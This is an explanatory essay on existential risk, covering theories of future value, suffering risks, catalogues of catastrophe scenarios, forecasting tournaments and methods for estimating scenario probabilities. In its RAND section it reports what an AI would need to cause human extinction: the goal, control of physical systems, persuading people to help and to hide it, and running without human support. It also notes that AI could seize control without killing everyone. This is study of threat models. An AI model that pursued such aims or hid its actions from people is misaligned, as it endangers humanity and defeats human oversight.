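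On a linear view, a small error in choosing how to use resources can lose most of the possible value. If the best use is a hundred times as good as the second best, a civilisation that fills the universe with the second best loses 99 per cent of the value, whereas one that wastes 1 per cent of the universe loses only 1 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect differences of this size because the best experiences seem far better than ordinary good ones. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is weak evidence about what minds unlike ours might feel.

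They also argue that most bounded views, on which value has a ceiling, are more demanding than they look. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe holds many other civilisations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny stretch of the curve that relates good things to value. That stretch is almost straight, so value is linear in practice. A view that applies the ceiling only to humanity's contribution avoids this, but may still be demanding because of how it treats bad things. Suppose it counts good and bad separately, with a ceiling for one and an equally distant floor for the other, and one happy solar system reaches more than halfway to the ceiling. One miserable solar system then reaches more than halfway to the floor, so a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would lose more than half its value if it contained just one.

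Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling removes this problem and makes a great future fairly easy to reach. But it oddly implies that a million galaxies of misery, offset by just enough happiness elsewhere, would count as a great future once somebody added a single pleasant solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. However, the implications of linear views are just as hard to accept. On the scores in the table, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than that any premise about how value adds up is right.

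MacAskill has since worked on an alternative with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, he observes that most existing theories rank a universe of identical copies of the best life above an equally large universe of varied and excellent lives. On the new view, each additional similar experience adds less value, so total value has a ceiling and variety matters. A reader objects that once others have felt enough of one kind of bliss, somebody's first taste of a new sweet could count for more than bringing that bliss to any number of people.

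People who disagree about what makes a future good could still strike a bargain. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, those who want a common-sense utopia take the Milky Way, and those who want as much well-being as possible take every other galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they want. This works less well between two groups whose values are both linear in resources, because each would want all the galaxies.

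### Futures worse than extinction

Bargaining also makes threats possible. A group might cause or threaten suffering to extract concessions from people who want to prevent it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied this closely, but think carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value even if it used only a small share of resources. A vast future could also contain more bad than good if a cruel ruler enjoyed hurting people, or if an indifferent civilisation spread factory farming or suffering digital minds across many worlds. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk.

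Some people think preventing these outcomes is more important than preventing extinction. They may believe that extreme suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, or that no amount of happiness for some can make up for the torture of others. The bottom row of the table of scores shows how much this can matter. Suppose survival leads to common-sense utopia in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and to the worst feasible future in the other. If the worst future scores −10,000, the expected value of survival is about 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, which is lower than extinction. If it scores −1, the expected value is almost exactly 0.8.

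Without a limit on how bad an outcome can count as being, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every calculation. A limit would avoid this, but *Optimization and its Discontents*, a Cosmos Institute critique of the saturation view, points out that a billion tortured lives could then count for about as much as a trillion. MacAskill acknowledges the difficulty. The question marks in Martin's table partly reflect the same doubt about how much weight suffering deserves.

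People can take these outcomes seriously without welcoming extinction. Killing people violates their rights, whatever a calculation about the far future may suggest, and anyone worried about suffering can work to make the futures in which humanity survives less cruel. There is also some reason for hope, since few people want others to suffer and a rich civilisation could prevent a great deal of suffering with a small share of its resources. But these facts offer less protection against suffering caused by indifference, as factory farming shows.

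### Objections to the standard

Many readers find it absurd to call a world of a hundred billion happy people a near-total loss. Moorhouse, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, partly agrees. He worries that scoring futures as fractions of the best makes a low-scoring future sound barren, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far. A low score means the future falls far short of what was possible, as a comfortable income falls far short of a billionaire's. Another contributor asks why anyone should aim for a near-best future they will probably miss, when they could make the future better by improving society.

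MacAskill recommends that humanity aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Existential risk would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while most options remained open. People can more easily tell whether a society has free debate and can repeal its laws than whether it has 10 per cent of all possible value.

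The Cosmos Institute objects that no theorist can calculate the best future. It draws on John Stuart Mill's view that people discover what is worth wanting through "experiments in living", and on Karl Popper's view that nobody can know today what others will learn tomorrow. This is a strong argument against trusting the numbers, but a weaker one against the worry behind them, because a society that stopped experimenting too early would also fail by Mill's standard.

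The 36-fold ratio could also draw attention away from preventing mass death. If a common-sense utopia counts for one part in 10,000, the deaths of eight billion people today hardly count, except through their effect on the future. MacAskill answers that consequences in the far future are only one part of morality, and duties to people now alive generally favour preventing catastrophes. Some work, such as stopping a small group from seizing power, serves both survival and flourishing. Where the two compete, the case for preventing deaths is firmer than the ratio suggests. On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as raising flourishing by an eighth of a point, but nobody knows how to produce that gain in flourishing or how to tell afterwards whether an attempt had worked.

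The most serious danger is that somebody acts on the argument by force. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* concludes that people who expect humanity never to find the right values should try to make their own values determine the future. Earlier utopian movements reasoned similarly. MacAskill rejects this and says that committing to any particular vision now would be a great mistake. But his warning may not restrain a ruler who is convinced that nearly all the value in the universe depends on getting values right. Williams's argument about blind spots should make such a ruler hesitate, because it applies to reformers as much as to everyone else. Williams would rather have legislatures write laws that expire unless people who have lived under them renew them.

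## How such scenarios are found and compared

The worst danger may be one that nobody has thought to list, so Williams's argument about moral blind spots applies to lists of dangers too. Researchers look for dangers by compiling catalogues, polling experts, trying to show that a disaster is impossible, and imagining that one has already happened. They then have to compare events that have mostly never occurred.

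### Lists and their gaps

The longest catalogue is probably the one Tähtinen and colleagues published in 2024. According to *What could go wrong?*, a review of such lists, they read 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and identified 153 possible crises. These include poor access to broadband and an established surveillance society. A list this broad misses little, but it doesn't show which crises could be existential.

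Some narrower lists of dangers leave out permanent tyranny. The UN's disaster-risk office started with 302 hazards and picked out ten that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The ten include nuclear weapons, deadly pandemics and harmful algal blooms, but not permanent tyranny. It is also missing from the eight dangers that the researcher Sepasspour found most often in 31 books and seven reports, although Ord includes it.

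In a 2024 exercise, 32 scientists submitted 96 issues that they thought others were neglecting, and kept the 15 that most of them considered important. "Supercharged surveillance states" made the final list. Voting removes one person's odd fears, but it can also remove a danger that only one specialist understands, as it probably would have done with mirror bacteria in 1992.

Surveys can at least measure how incomplete a list of scenarios seems to experts. Sam Clarke and colleagues asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that the cause was each of five named scenarios or "other". The median answer for "other" was 20 per cent, higher than for any named scenario. (This figure assumes that AI has caused a catastrophe, so it isn't the overall chance of an unknown disaster.) The 75 respondents also disagreed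 widely. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70 per cent or more.

Martin read what respondents wrote under "other". Some described automated systems failing in combination, infrastructure becoming fragile, or values and institutions slowly eroding. He created his categories of decay, totalitarianism and non-anthropocentric disasters partly to cover these answers, and wrote a short story for each scenario so that readers would all picture the same thing.

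### Martin's ratings

Martin scored his scenarios from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, meaning the chance that a scenario, if it happened, would lead to an existential catastrophe. He meant these intuitive scores only to show which scenarios deserve more research. Four of the scenarios he classed as decay are below.

| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
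| Misaligned Metrics | Many companies rush out unreliable AI, and people rely on it anyway | 7 | 2 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | One AI company becomes too powerful to regulate | 6 | 3 |
| Cascading Collapse | A cyberattack spreads through AI-run networks around the world | 4 | 4 |
| Heaven on Earth | People become addicted to virtual worlds and artificial companions | 3 | 4 |

The two scores can put scenarios in a rough order, but multiplying them isn't justified, because nothing suggests that a severity of 4 is twice as bad as a 2. The product would put the monopoly first with 18. A severity of 10 stands for certain existential catastrophe, so on an even scale a 4 would mean a 40 per cent chance. Yet Martin calls extinction from Cascading Collapse very unlikely, and compares the damage to that of a major non-nuclear war.

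He used words instead of numbers for whole categories. He thought decay was more plausible than war, but he ranked war higher because it has precedents and a clear route to mass destruction.

The method is weakest here because a clear route makes a danger easier to study, and a danger without one may simply be less well understood. Martin warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a scenario is likely because it continues present trends. People tend to underestimate how strongly others will react once the harm becomes obvious.

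### Trying to show that extinction is impossible

In 2025 three RAND researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate as possible means.

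The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if AI launched all of them. It judged an engineered pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities would be a serious obstacle. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to places that were still habitable, but deliberate geoengineering could in principle leave no such places. The report found that AI could not cause extinction in any of these ways by accident, and that doing so deliberately would be extremely difficult.

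The team also found four things that AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that could cause it, and persuade people to help and to hide what was happening. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because society would collapse before the last survivors died. People who wanted everyone dead would already have the goal, but they would find the fourth condition very hard to meet because they would be living through the same collapse.

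This sort of search can refute the claim that extinction is impossible by finding a single convincing scenario. The team came close enough to finding one that Vermeer says the idea of extinction is "not absurd". Finding none would have been much weaker evidence that extinction is impossible, because three people looked at three kinds of threat and there may be others.

Critics object more fundamentally that AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. In May 1940 German bombing killed roughly 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of about nine million surrendered within a day or so. If humanity lost control permanently, that could be an existential catastrophe even without extinction, and whoever was in control would have plenty of time to cause extinction. The critics are right about what counts as existential, but they also need separate evidence that the loss of control would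 be permanent. The Dutch were free again after five years because armies from outside liberated them.

Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He may be right, but this is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and a search for extinction scenarios can't settle it. His advice to have fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance makes sense on almost any estimate of the risk.

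### Events with no record

History is a good guide to natural dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a calculation, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that puts the chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. That limit may be too low for today, because early humans did not depend on power grids and global trade. Our survival so far is little evidence about the risk from engineered diseases or AI. Also, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it, people can only ever observe a history without one.

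*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the habit of judging future risks only by past ones. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Its mathematical model borrows from insurance, where the expected yearly loss from one kind of event is the number of events expected per year multiplied by the average damage. An analyst lists the kinds of event and adds up their expected losses, so any kind missing from the list counts as zero.

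Suppose, with invented figures, that familiar accidents cost $1 billion a year, and that an event which has never happened has a 1 in 200 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. That event adds $5 billion a year to the expected loss. An estimate based only on past accidents would miss five sixths of the total, but it would look right in most decades because the event would not occur.

Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance analysts to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. Separating the teams is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may find it hard to call it unlikely. The process could also reduce alarm if the analysts found a frightening scenario implausible. But while insurers can estimate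 the value of a city's buildings, nobody has comparable data on whether a surveillance state would last a thousand years.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to explain why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. The paper, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

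The nine predictions are the useful part because they were written down in advance and can be checked against what happens, whereas almost anyone can claim after a disaster to have seen it coming. They cover how the first attack would occur, so they can't show whether one is likely. They can be tested only if an attack happens, and a single attack would be a small test.

This method works less well for existential catastrophes, because nobody could learn from the result. Analysts would have to predict earlier and smaller events instead. For example, someone who expects people to lose influence gradually could predict how much money companies will let AI spend without supervision by 2030.

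### Estimates of the overall risk

The best-known estimates look easy to compare until one checks what each of them counts.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe of any kind | Next hundred years | 1 in 6 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims | Next hundred years | 1 in 10 |
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | Human extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
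| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 9% |

Ord's 1 in 6 and the conference's 19 per cent are nearly the same number, but Ord's includes permanent collapse and tyranny, which the conference figure leaves out, so the conference figure is much more pessimistic. The survey respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes someone saying of people who give probabilities of doom, "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

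The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters. They made forecasts, read one another's reasons, and could win money for persuading others. *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to a shared answer. They didn't reach one, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

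Practical problems limited what the written discussions achieved. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and one had forgotten the argument by then. Most of their teammates used anonymous usernames. One forecast about pandemics took an hour and a half. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A few live conversations might have achieved more.

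The deeper reason seems to be that the two sides had little to test their disagreement against. The participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future, so events in the next few years were unlikely to prove either side wrong. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from disease and nuclear weapons as high, which suggests that a general sense of the world's danger shaped their answers. The mix of participants also affected the results. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

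The form of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format affected the tournament's participants less. That is probably true, but nobody had measured it.

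The size of the disagreement also varies greatly between risks. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074 per cent for nuclear war, 0.01 per cent for engineered disease and 0.38 per cent for AI. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent for nuclear war, 3.3 per cent for engineered disease and 10 per cent for AI. They almost agree about nuclear war, which has been studied for decades and involves arsenals that can be counted. Ord's figure is about 26 times as high as theirs for AI and about 330 times as high for engineered disease, and specialists also dispute his estimate for disease. They also disagree about whether engineered disease or nuclear war is the greater risk. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, which explains some of these differences, but surely not one of several hundredfold.

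By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI and been too optimistic about green technology. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that recent trends would continue.

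The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no relationship between the two. The superforecasters' errors about AI still justify giving their 0.38 per cent estimate for AI less weight than their figure for nuclear war, but not adopting Ord's 10 per cent, because AI could improve faster than expected without being that dangerous. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030.

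### Checking a story step by step

Breaking a scenario into steps and asking for evidence at each one is more useful than estimating an overall probability, which doesn't show where the scenario is weak. The next question is whether people could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a typical sequence for a sudden catastrophe: something dangerous begins, it has serious effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails.

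Martin's Cascading Collapse is a good scenario to try. In the story, hackers working for a rogue state attack a country's financial system, and the damage spreads through AI-run networks until tens of millions of people worldwide lose access to their money and essential services.

Past cyberattacks and outages are good evidence for the early steps, in which essential services fail and the failure spreads, and this makes the whole story feel realistic. But no such failure has stayed out of control worldwide for months, and whether one could depends largely on how far companies come to rely on the same AI systems. Even the story doesn't support the last step, from a global catastrophe to an existential one, because Martin's experts slowly rebuild.

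Some scenarios need different steps. A gradual loss of human influence might involve no disaster, so the last question would be whether people still had a realistic way to take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that blocking one step reduces the risk from that path only, since others may lead to the same outcome.

Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A scenario that names the countries, the year and the weapon has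 the same effect on readers. The detail is still useful because it shows which steps need evidence, but it should lower the estimate of how likely that exact story is.

Multiplying the steps can mislead in the other direction. The probability of a whole story is

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2), and so on.

Splitting a scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can understate its likelihood, because the later steps may be much more likely once the first has happened. Ten independent steps with a 70 per cent chance each give a total under 3 per cent, and twenty give less than 0.1 per cent. If the first of ten steps has a 70 per cent chance and each of the other nine has a 95 per cent chance given what came before, the scenario has a 44 per cent chance. There may also be several routes to the same outcome. Five independent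 routes with a 2.8 per cent chance each give about a 13 per cent chance that at least one occurs.

An alarmed writer can also make survival look unlikely by listing ten things that must all go right. If each has a 90 per cent chance, multiplying them gives humanity only a 35 per cent chance of surviving. It helps to estimate the probability of the whole scenario first, then estimate the steps, and find out why the two answers differ.

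### Chance and share of value lost

Once scenarios have rough probabilities, the simplest way to rank them is to multiply the chance of each by the share of the future's value it would destroy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing extinction this century, and that the world has a 10 per cent chance of settling permanently into a pleasant but limited state that loses 30 per cent of what was possible.

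| Scenario | Chance | Share lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in a pandemic | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5 points |
| A pleasant world that can't improve | 10% | 30% | 3 points |

The expected loss from the pleasant world is six times that from extinction. If a reader thinks value levels off, so that the pleasant world keeps 98 per cent of what was possible, its expected loss falls to 0.2 points and extinction ranks first. This reversal depends only on the reader's values, and it happens whenever they think the pleasant world loses less than 5 per cent. A reader who cares only about people now alive may see no loss in it, while one who fears astronomical suffering may judge that some other scenario loses more than 100 per cent of possible value.

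In this example, the change in values alters one of the scores fifteenfold, whereas the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed only sixfold in their estimates of extinction risk. Disagreement about values, which better forecasting won't remove, can therefore matter more than disagreement about what will happen.

Ranking problems also differs from ranking ways to address them. A programme that could remove a tenth of the pandemic risk would save 0.05 points. If the same effort could remove only a thousandth of the chance of the limited world, it would save 0.003 points. The pandemic programme would then be the better choice even for the first reader, who thinks the limited world is the larger problem.

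### What outsiders can't check

Publicising a danger can increase it, so some of the evidence for these rankings should stay unpublished. Readers then can't examine the step they most doubt. When a specialist says that a weapon is feasible, outsiders can't tell whether the specialist is right, mistaken or swayed by years of thinking about little else.

Independent reviewers with access to the details could publish their verdict and how confident they are, without giving reasons that would help an attacker. Trust in their verdict would depend partly on who chose them. Specialists could also make public predictions about safer questions, such as how well novices will do in the next laboratory trial. Those who were repeatedly wrong would deserve less trust on the secret questions. Correct predictions would be weaker evidence of good judgment on those questions, because the tournament's short-run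 results revealed little about its long-run estimates.
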